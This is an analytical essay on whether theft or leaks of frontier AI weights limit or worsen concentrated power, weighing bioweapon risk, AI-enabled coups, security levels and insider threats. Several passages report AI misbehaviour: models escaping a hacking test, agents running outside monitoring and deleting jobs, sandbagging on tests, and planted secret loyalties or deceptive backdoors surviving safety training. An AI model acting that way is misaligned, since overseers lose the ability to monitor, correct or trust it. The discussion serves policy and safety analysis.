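People who make this argument worry most about biology. Anthropic says it passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Legitimate biologists complain about such limits, and the company admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Someone who had the weights could put those requests to Fable 5 directly.

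Amodei argues that attackers may have a large advantage with biological weapons. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending a population would take years even in the best case, as it did when the American government rushed COVID-19 vaccines into production. He therefore disputes the claim in the July open letter, which Microsoft published, that wide access to AI necessarily favours defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers.

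In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face investigation is some evidence for the letter's side, because an open-weight model helped where closed ones refused. A single investigation cannot show that defenders generally gain more, and the result may not extend to biological threats, since it is easier to patch software quickly than to vaccinate a population. There is separate evidence on how criminals have used models outside their makers' control.

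The claim about terrorists is weakest on how they would get the weights. Few terrorist groups could break into a leading developer. The Free Press Journal reports that assessors think the companies' current security may hold against ordinary cybercriminals. A terrorist group would more likely depend on someone else to publish, sell or pass on the weights, and a state that had stolen them would have little reason to do so. Terrorists are therefore mostly a danger if the weights leak publicly.

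A leaked model could be more dangerous than an equally capable published one. A developer that plans to release weights can test them first, remove some dangerous abilities or decide against releasing them. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which might be a version the developer never meant to release. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that each one's risk is judged by its test results rather than by prior assumptions.

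### A developer that builds on the copy

People can also build new models from a stolen one. Toh and Jain describe how people turn a model that passed its safety tests into many others. One person trains the safeguards out, another combines the result with a second model, and a third connects it to tools so that it can act without supervision. The original tests provide little evidence about how these versions behave, and nobody has to test them before using them.

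This matters most when the original model is safe only because of the precautions around it. A developer may find that a model sometimes deceives its users or ignores instructions, and may keep it inside the company and monitor it while researchers study the problem. Someone who steals the weights gets a model with the same flaw, may not get the test results, and has no obligation to monitor it. Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese project racing to catch up would skip the precautions a responsible American one would take. He also saw isolating the weights as the first defence against an AI that nobody could control.

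Scott Alexander's essay casts doubt on part of this. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human aims, so hobbyists would not be ruining a situation the big companies have under control. He adds that if the companies did solve the problem, their lead over open-weight models would limit any threat from those models. His first point applies equally to stolen weights, but the second does not, because a thief who copies the leader's newest model is not six months behind. A careless developer with that copy would be using the most powerful system in existence, and no stronger system would be available to help contain what the developer built.

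### When the thief is an authoritarian government

A single theft can both break a monopoly and strengthen an authoritarian government. If China's Ministry of State Security copied a model that only one American company had, two organizations would have it instead of one, but the Chinese government's power over more than a billion people might also grow.

Which effect is larger depends partly on what the government could already do. Much of the work of surveillance is sorting through messages, camera footage and records, and a model that anyone can lawfully download may do it well enough. The state's access to data and its supply of chips would then matter more than a stolen frontier model. The stolen model would help more with work where a lead of a few months matters, such as finding unknown weaknesses in foreign computer systems. If that is right, the theft does more to narrow the power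 gap between the two states than to increase the thief's control at home. The stolen model might matter more at home to a ruler who wanted AI to replace officials or police who could refuse orders, because that would take much more capable models.

Amodei writes that the most dangerous model of all may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. The danger comes from exclusive access. If an American spy copied that model, the theft would be the kind of involuntary check that defenders of leaks describe, and few people who want American weights guarded would object. They want to prevent theft from the United States because they trust it more than China, so their objection is not to theft itself.

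### Whether the leader deserves the advantage

The case against leaks can hold even if the leading AI developer is untrustworthy, and the claim about terrorists requires hardly any trust in the developer. A company that filters out requests for biological weapons only because it fears lawsuits is still a safer holder of the weights than someone planning an attack.

The argument that leaks arm reckless developers assumes that the leading company is more careful than whoever takes its model, and the record on this is mixed. OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, so a leading company can lose control of a model without any theft. That does not make a thief more careful, but it means the world loses less when the leader is no longer the only one with the model.

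The argument about hostile states requires the most trust, because it asks people to accept sole control by the leading developer and its government. Aschenbrenner wrote of preserving "the free world against the authoritarian states". He reported one security expert's estimate that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of Chinese theft to single digits. His proposed protections included intense vetting, constant monitoring of staff, less freedom to leave and the threat of prison for leaking secrets. These measures would make it harder for an employee to expose an American official who misused the model, a danger Aschenbrenner did not discuss in the chapter.

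The June 2026 order is some evidence of that danger. The government's letter cut off every customer in the world from two models, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Supporters of tight security can cite the episode as proof that withdrawal works. But a foreign hospital or newspaper that relied on Fable 5 could reasonably conclude that a copy outside American control would be worth having.

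Others distrust the companies more than the government. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune. Another critic claimed to have heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, but this is hearsay from an opponent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejects the accusation that he wants to shield his business from competition. Anthropic profits when its weights stay secret, and many of its critics profit when models are free, as Nvidia does by selling the chips that run them. These interests don't settle which side is right about the danger.

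Toh and Jain admit that restricting the most capable models concentrates power in fewer hands, and that some weights will leak anyway. They propose taking decisions about access away from developers. Small models for teaching would stay open to everyone, users of stronger models would have to register, and independent regulators would set the terms on which vetted organisations could use the most powerful models. This would restrain a company that wanted to keep a model for itself or its friends, but it would do little against a government that could overrule its own regulators.

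## The case for guarding weights and checking power by rules

Some people fear that a president or a chief executive will use a powerful model to take over a country, but think that a leak is a bad way to prevent it. They want developers to guard their weights, and they want laws, contracts and outside inspectors to restrain whoever controls the model. They disagree about how strong the security needs to be, partly because the strongest security may give more power to the people they want to restrain.

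### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, begins with the risk in any coup that soldiers and officials will refuse to take part. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have seldom faced coup attempts, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

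AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve the army while working for that person. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. All three would require AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and Forethought wants the defences in place before it arrives.

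It predicts that fewer companies will have the best AI models and that fewer people inside those companies will have access to them. The number of leading developers may fall as training costs rise, as one company's AI speeds up that company's own research, or as a government merges rivals in the name of security. Inside each developer, managers may restrict the best model because it is dangerous while exempting themselves. The researchers who now need the model for their work may lose their jobs once AI can do the research. A chief executive could then command the equivalent of millions of expert staff, and could train the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

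The same executive could order the AI systems that build the next model to make it secretly loyal. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and the army might eventually buy one of these models. In 2025, Forethought judged that secretly training a prominent model this way would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. Automated research would remove the first difficulty, since no engineer would have to take part.

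### When the plotter is the thief

Model theft can help someone plotting a coup, even though some people welcome leaks because a copy in a rival's hands ends exclusive access. Forethought wants developers to log how people use their models, write limits into their contracts with governments, and train models to refuse to help with coups. Someone who steals a copy can avoid all of these safeguards. An official who took one of the versions that developers keep without safeguards for research could plan a coup on hidden servers while everyone else had a version that refused such requests. A government that held its supplier's weights could ignore the supplier's terms.

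Someone who can alter the weights is even more dangerous. Forethought thinks leaders inside AI companies are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but it also warns that a foreign adversary could break in and plant one. A third danger is that many military systems may share flaws because one developer's AI designed them. A plotter with a stolen copy of the model that controls an army's drones could search it for such flaws in private, then use them to disable some drones and seize others. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

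Secret loyalties also make theft less useful as a check. If a foreign government stole a model that secretly served its owner's chief executive, it would be taking advice from a system built to favour the person it hoped to restrain. The model might give misleading answers or hold back its best work. Retraining the copy might not fix this. In a 2024 experiment that Forethought cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively in certain circumstances, and the behaviour survived safety training.

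### Security that binds the people in charge

A security team usually protects a company's leaders from outsiders. Forethought wants it to protect the model from the leaders as well, because senior executives may already be authorized to use the unrestricted model or may demand access. Forethought proposes that several people approve such access, that different teams control different stages of development, and that at least two people review all code.

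Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one number. If the developer stores the fingerprint in several safe places, inspectors can later check that nobody has tampered with the file. A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training, though, because the developer takes it only at the end. To find such loyalties, Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. Even then, auditors with much weaker AI than the company's might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

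Its other main proposal is to share the use of powerful models, and the right circle of users depends on the ability in question:

- For *military research*, several government bodies should oversee the work, and access should stay narrow.
- *Hacking ability* should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and spread more widely once they have fixed the worst weaknesses.
- *AI research ability* should go to employees and auditors, so that no small group can build a loyalty that others cannot detect.
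- *Strategy and persuasion* should be public wherever possible. Otherwise the company's board and staff, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments should have the same access as the head of state.

A developer can sort users this way only while it hosts the model. It can open the hacking functions to a power company's security team and keep them closed to everyone else. A stolen file contains all of the model's abilities, so a leak that helped an opposition party plan its strategy would also help a terrorist group design weapons. This is the main reason someone who wants wider access may still want the weights kept secure.

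### A rival's copy and everyone's copy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that a public leak of weights able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A leak would be permanent and would reach terrorists, who are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The paper warns that a similar group could do far worse with a model's help.

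They therefore want companies to be able to withstand well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model out of conviction. That is roughly RAND's SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly reached or nearly reached. They do not ask companies to keep out the most capable states. That could take years, and would mean removing many researchers who could not get a security clearance and moving the rest to an isolated site. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They consider expelling researchers self-defeating, since those researchers would take their skills abroad.

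Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal to use deterrence to stop a superpower from dominating the others. It is named after and modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dared to strike first. Its proponents argue that any state that built an AI vastly better than its rivals' would threaten their survival if it kept control of the system, and might threaten everyone's if it lost control. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They could do this fairly easily, because a data centre depends on power, cooling and software that hackers can attack, and no defence can now protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long. Any state that tried for a monopoly would expect sabotage, so it would hold back.

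The scheme requires keeping the weights from terrorists while letting rival states see enough of each other's projects to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. A completely hidden project could alarm a rival into attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept spying as a way to provide this visibility, but they prefer agreed inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report a verdict without revealing trade secrets. They also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

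Hendrycks and colleagues place theft beside covert sabotage on their scale of hostile acts, above ordinary spying and below open cyberattacks. Unlike sabotage, theft leaves the owner's model running. A rival with its own copy has less reason to attack, which might calm a crisis. But if the model can do AI research, both states could use it to race towards AI that neither can control, the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent. They also assume that a state will guard what it steals, but terrorists could get an American model from an agency that stole it and stored it carelessly.

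MAIM gives little protection to the citizens of the country that built the model. A foreign government sabotages a project because it feels threatened, and a leader who wanted AI only to crush opponents at home might be able to reassure that government. One of the security measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* could even help such a leader. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden back doors, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. A company allowed to hide back doors from thieves would find it easier to hide a secret loyalty from its customers.

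### Guarding the file and letting the ideas go

*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, published in early 2025 by Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues against the view that protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth trying. Brundage accepts much of the case for that view, noting that Chinese hackers stole millions of sensitive security clearance applications from an American government agency, and that the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to protect it. He also doubts that companies can keep most of their research methods secret.

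Weights are easier to guard because of their size, and because customers and most employees only need to send the model questions and receive answers. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure email and online shopping, which billions of people depend on but very few can access. He wants a company to be able to say with high confidence that no weights can leave its data centre unless several parties approve. Equipment on the cables would pass only expected kinds of data, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Guards would protect the building, nobody would approach the chips unobserved, and hired experts would repeatedly try to break in.

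Like Stein-Perlman, Brundage thinks no company can afford all this alone. He wants governments to fund research that every company can use, and companies to publish the secure designs they develop. One priority is confidential computing, chip features that protect data while the chip processes it. When he wrote, these features did not yet work for the largest models. He would not apply such protection to every model, and he sees benefits in publishing some.

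His test of success is that stealing a model should cost much more than building an equivalent one. He notes that the attack on Natanz reportedly cost about a billion dollars, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the final training run of Grok 4. The test suits a thief who wants to save money, but a government may care more about time, and one that cannot buy enough chips may be unable to build an equivalent at any price. Such a government could rationally spend more on the theft than the owner spent on the model. Even so, raising the cost of theft would keep out every attacker with a smaller budget, including the terrorists and leakers whom Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

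Brundage says little about owners who misuse their own models. His rule that several parties must approve any transfer could also restrain a chief executive, but only if the executive can't appoint or dismiss all the approvers.

### Fewer hands on the model

The main objection to guarding the weights is that it concentrates power. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes what RAND's top two security levels would mean for staff. They might need to hold the right citizenship and have no close family in a hostile state. They would answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. Many would work in sealed, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects such rules to drive people away and slow research.

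The people who remain would be easier for their leaders to control. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one person exposes it is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 know. Real people do not decide independently, and staff at an isolated site, who have all passed the same vetting and fear the same prison sentence, may be even less likely to speak out.

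How much security weakens oversight depends on what it restricts. A company can let only a dozen people copy the weights while thousands still use the model, read its logs and attend the meetings where managers decide its purpose. Almost everyone who could expose a plot can still do so, although few people can publish the model. Brundage mostly takes this approach. Sealed rooms and compartments, where each employee knows only one part of the work, weaken oversight much more. Belfield blames such secrecy for some of the worst errors of the Cold War, including American fears of a "missile gap" and Soviet fears of falling behind in biological weapons, because few people could check the claims.

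The strongest security also depends on the state. American law generally forbids companies to turn away foreign applicants unless the government requires it, so Belfield thinks companies will not adopt the top security levels unless the government requires all of them to and helps them do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. A government that supplies this intelligence and vets the staff will have great influence over the company. That influence could help restrain a reckless chief executive, but it would make it easier for a president to take control of the model.

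Belfield compares three ways of building the most advanced AI: private companies, a single national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria, four of which are most relevant to this question.

| Criterion | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
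| Hard for those in charge to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. But they express the objection well, since the project that best protects its weights from theft is the one whose leaders could most easily abuse them.

Belfield prefers the allied partnership, which would grow in stages. Chip makers would eventually sell their newest chips to it first, or only to it, and the companies' own frontier projects would merge into it. He concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but argues that rising costs are already reducing the number of developers. He also argues that a partnership is harder to abuse than a secret national project such as the Manhattan Project, which hid its funding from the Cabinet, the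 Vice President and Congress. Several governments would have to debate the spending, and no leader could easily persuade all of them in secret to join a surprise attack.

The allies' protection is weaker than this suggests. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and consult the allies or merely inform them. They could leave, but by then the partnership might have first claim on the newest chips, and its data centres would be in the United States. Their bargaining power is greatest before they join, while the Netherlands can still withhold chip-making machines and Taiwan can withhold chips.

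Forethought, by contrast, advises against merging AI projects into one unless other dangers make it necessary. It accepts that a single project might guard the weights better and face less pressure to race. But it argues that outsiders with weaker AI could not reliably test that project's models for secret loyalties, and that the project, having no competitors, would have less reason to share its best ones. Any flaw or secret loyalty in its systems would also affect the governments and armies that depended on it. Forethought's preference for several well-guarded companies fits Brundage's plan to share the cost of security. Together they seem the better safeguard against a coup, provided the companies remain close enough in ability to test one another's models.

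### Letting outsiders inside the fence

Strong security can also help outsiders check what the owner does. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for transparency, but a rival that inspects a data centre learns little if unrecorded copies of the model are running elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that, under any agreement on how states may use a model, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy, so the weights might have to stay at a few sites, under security that another party can verify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that physically enforces custody of the weights and could back up promises about who may use a model and how. A single leak would make such promises worthless, because the copy could run anywhere.

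This can restrain the owner only if the inspectors are independent and can see how people use the model as well as where the weights are. A very secure site may still be a good place to plan a coup if only its own government inspects it.

Outsiders also need lawful access to capable models, because without it they may turn to models that nobody monitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that policies that only restrict open models may reduce visibility without reducing risk proportionately, and argues for governed alternatives. Forethought's plan to share AI capabilities under supervision would meet part of this need, but only as long as the developer is willing to keep sharing.

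### A rule and a leak compared

A court, legislature, auditor or supplier can enforce a rule, usually after someone brings them evidence. This takes time, and in a well-hidden plot the evidence may never appear. A foreign spy agency or a single angry employee can take the weights without proving anything to anyone. Theft is therefore a quicker check, but it leaves the decision to people who answer to nobody in the country affected and who may have no interest in protecting its citizens.

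A rule can target a specific danger by forbidding one use of AI by one official. Forethought proposes, for instance, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that government AI should not serve a party's interests. Theft tends to hit whichever developer has the weakest security, which may not be the most dangerous one. For example, an honest company with careless staff is more exposed to theft than a ruthless security service that trains its models in secret.

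Courts can overturn a bad rule and governments can withdraw one, but no one can reverse a public leak, however mistaken the leaker was. The one advantage of this permanence is that a usurper can't reverse the leak either.

The greatest weakness of rules is that powerful people can switch them off. Someone who has seized power can dismiss the auditors and ignore the judges, and can start well before the coup by cutting the list of people with access. Forethought admits this but argues that many rules would still help. A government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own as long as the supplier hosts the model. Other powerful people will defend arrangements that give them a say. Many would-be usurpers are also opportunists who would never try without an easy chance.

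Technology could make some rules harder to cancel. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, which would give each party a veto. Such chips still need years of development, and a state that controlled them might find a way around the approval requirement. The requirement would also apply only to new training runs, not to finished models.

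The powerful can weaken an involuntary check too, by improving their security before anyone steals the model. They have less control over a copy already in foreign hands, though they can stop selling chips to its holder and order domestic cloud companies not to run it. A usurper with the resources of a major state is therefore well placed to defeat both kinds of check, more so than a company's chief executive acting alone.

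Lawful copies in several places would combine some advantages of both. Belfield suggests that his partnership could send the finished weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which would run the model for local users under supervision. Suppliers can cut off closed models and governments can restrict open ones, so *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly advises countries that rely on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights and enough computing power to run them. An American president could order every copy in the United States deleted, but would have to persuade or threaten foreign custodians to delete theirs. The weights would be held by chosen governments and companies rather than by whoever managed to steal them. However, each extra copy gives thieves another site to attack, so the weights would be only as secure as the least secure custodian.

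## Who can steal frontier weights and who can use them

Whether leaks limit anyone's power depends on who can take a model's weights and what they can do with them. A developer might keep out a criminal gang but have little chance against an intelligence agency. Someone who gets the weights might own too few chips to make much use of them.

### How well the leading companies guard their weights

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. The assessments that the Financial Times described on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

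The two estimates make progress look slower than it is because of how the scale works. RAND defines each level by the attacker it would stop, so when attackers improve, a company has to add defences just to stay at the same level. A company that lacks only one or two of the SL3 measures also still counts as SL2.

According to Daily Sabah, that account relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has examined how both companies protect themselves, made the same judgement under her own name. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In the Greek outlet Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI called the security of its models a basic priority and said it had many layers of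 protection, some of which use AI. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers. Neither company gave a different rating in the replies Newsit reported.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, which is its own label and not a level on RAND's scale. They are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through software flaws nobody else has found, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic conceded this in the risk report it published in August, and added that no leading developer can yet stop such insiders or states. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, although it does have a reason to say that its rivals are no better.

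The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave, as RAND recommended, and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten and blacked out the caveats without saying which six controls they apply to. This keeps useful information from attackers, but outsiders have to take the strength of the controls largely on trust.

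Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting model weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences. And as the company blocks other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing is better evidence of what the company believes about its security than a general warning would be. Lawyers fill such filings with possible risks, partly to protect the company, but this one also disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead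 Of IPO*. A company in a close race would hardly accept such a delay if it thought its existing protection was good enough for the next model.

The filing also shows that a company can be wrong about its own defences. Anthropic had told an outside partner to keep its models off the internet during cybersecurity tests, but an error left the connection open, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Nobody stole weights, but the error matters because plans for the highest security levels rely on keeping machines disconnected.

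A thief who did get in might find unreleased models as well as the public ones. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including one it calls Model 2. The headline of *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as stronger than what the company sells. According to rud.is, Fable 5, which is on general sale, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. The two differ in that Fable 5 has a broader set of filters around it, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have those of Mythos 5.

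### What is known about theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models by 2024, but these were public postings and involved no known intelligence service. In 2025, Edouard and Jeremie Harris described an attack that took intellectual property, possibly including weights, from a data centre.

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but in September he complained that neither had been as open as he had asked, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

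Ro Khanna, who represents a Silicon Valley district and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent letters dated 30 September to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and about their protections against such attempts. Khanna wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity.

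Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that few cases of stolen weights are known and that the companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters. When he wrote, Khanna was in the House minority, so he could request the data but could not compel the companies to provide it. The December coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic described weak protection but reported no theft.

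### How much the silence proves

The lack of known cases is good evidence that nobody has posted a leading closed model online, because thousands of people would have noticed. It is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen one secretly.

SecurityWeek points out that the owner may never notice a theft, because copying leaves the original file unaltered. Many other security failures are noticed only because something breaks. The August risk report describes AI agents at Anthropic that ran outside the company's monitoring. According to rud.is, staff discovered them because one agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs. If the agents had only read files, the company might never have known.

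Intruders can also stay hidden for a long time. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hackers chose more than 200 high-value organisations to spy on, including Microsoft and several American government departments. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in an interview that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). The victims never fully established what the hackers had copied. Nevo added that governments often classify such losses and companies tend to play them down.

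Ladish points to leaked National Security Agency records as a rough check on how many attacks stay hidden. Most of the targets listed in them never appear among publicly known attacks. The records cover one agency's work some years ago, and AI companies are now under much closer scrutiny than most of those targets were, but the records still support what RAND's specialists said about the secrecy of top-tier attacks.

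If thefts rarely become public, the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%. If the chance of publicity were 80%, their estimate should fall to about 17%. The companies' ability to detect theft, which outsiders cannot measure, therefore matters more than how long the public has gone without hearing of one.

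Anthropic's filing to offer shares to the public is also evidence against a theft having already happened. A company making such an offer has to tell investors about facts that would matter to them, and the known loss of its best model would almost certainly be one. Anthropic therefore probably did not know of such a loss when it filed, though it could not disclose a theft it had failed to notice.

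Chinese AI companies have also collected millions of answers from American models, which suggests they don't have the weights. But a spy agency that had them might not share them with a commercial company, since a sudden improvement in that company's product could reveal the theft. The evidence is almost as consistent with one intelligence service quietly using a stolen copy as with nobody having stolen a frontier model.

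### Criminals, insiders and states

The December rating suggests that a company at SL3 should stop most criminal gangs but is not built to stop a capable state. If weights leave such a company, a state has probably taken them, so foreign intelligence services hold most of the power to break its monopoly on a model.

It is unclear which criminal groups could steal weights. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that Ladish describes as mostly teenagers, broke into Nvidia, Microsoft and the login company Okta. It took source code from Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. The group needed no rare tools. Ladish treats SL3 as roughly the security level that would keep such a group out, so a clever and persistent gang may still be able to break into a company just short of it.

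AI may also be making criminals more capable. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools in bulk. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic believes AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes the main gain as speed and reach, since attackers can now do more with fewer people.

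If Anthropic is right, lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier to criminals, even if the companies' defences stay the same. But besides skill, a state has advantages that a gang lacks: it can pay for an operation that lasts years, recruit or threaten employees, and shelter its hackers from arrest. The companies are also using AI to defend themselves. Anthropic's evidence comes only from attackers who used its own models and got caught, so we can learn little from it about how a gang would do against a company that expects an attack.

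It is harder to say which security level stops insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, but Anthropic's August report excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its protections can handle. Nevo argued in 2024 that no chief executive has 50 employees they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, if each could copy the file alone and decided independently, the chance that none would steal it is about 36%.

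Under the rule that two people must approve access, if each of the 50 has a 2% chance of being willing, the chance that at least two are willing falls to about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other without alerting anyone. Nevo's figure also looks high for people who would publish a model. Several companies have run closed frontier models for years with staff who could reach the weights, and a public leak would have been obvious. None has happened, which suggests that such people are rarer than one in fifty, or that the controls work. This is weaker evidence about employees who would sell the file to a foreign government, because they would keep the sale quiet.

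States are the attackers that present defences do not cover. Ladish thinks the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so takes so many resources that they have to choose their targets. China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through contractors with weaker security, even though the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the designs and had every reason to protect them. Leading AI models are now likely to be near the top of such states' target lists. There is therefore good evidence that a developer cannot keep its weights secret from a handful of the most capable states, but little evidence that the same is true for other attackers.

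### How many copies a thief can run

China had to build factories before it could turn the stolen F-35 plans into aircraft. A thief with a model's weights does not have to build anything, but does need chips. A model runs well only if its weights fit in the chips' own fast memory, so a large model has to be spread over several chips.

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes when each weight is stored in one byte. Holding the weights alone requires at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The chips also need room for the conversations in progress, and servers usually hold eight chips each, so 16 is a more practical number. The published Kimi K3 file uses a lower precision, averaging about four and a half bits per weight, at which nine chips could hold the weights. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the figures for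 a stolen one could be higher or lower.

A small company or a criminal gang could afford two servers. The difference between small and large actors is how many copies of the model they can run at the same time. The table assumes 16 chips per copy and a rental price of about two dollars per chip-hour, the figure Epoch AI used for Nvidia's H100. Newer chips cost more, so the rents in the table are on the low side.

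| Chips | Copies running at once | Rent for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | about $280,000 |
| 10,000 | 625 | about $175 million |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | about $17.5 billion |

The top row represents a well-funded gang, the middle row a government that has made the stolen model a priority, and the bottom row a leading developer. A million chips is a reasonable guess for the developer. At the same rental price, the nearly $10 billion that Epoch estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter would pay for about two million. An owner with a million chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model as a thief with 10,000.

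An owner with a hundred times as many chips as a thief could have a smaller advantage in practice. Most of a company's chips are busy serving customers or training the next model. If the owner could spare only a tenth of them for a plan, its advantage over a thief who used every chip would be tenfold. More copies of a model also do not always produce proportionally better results. If results grew only with the square root of the number of copies, a hundredfold advantage in chips would give a tenfold advantage in output. But the owner has engineers who know how to run the model efficiently, and it will move to a newer model while the thief still depends on the stolen one.

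The number of copies matters most for work that has to cover a whole population or move faster than a rival. Reading every citizen's messages, replacing thousands of officials and running an automated research programme all take a lot of computing power. Researchers at Forethought had this scale in mind when they warned that a chief executive could command the equivalent of millions of expert staff. A thief with 625 copies could not match that workforce and could do little to slow it down.

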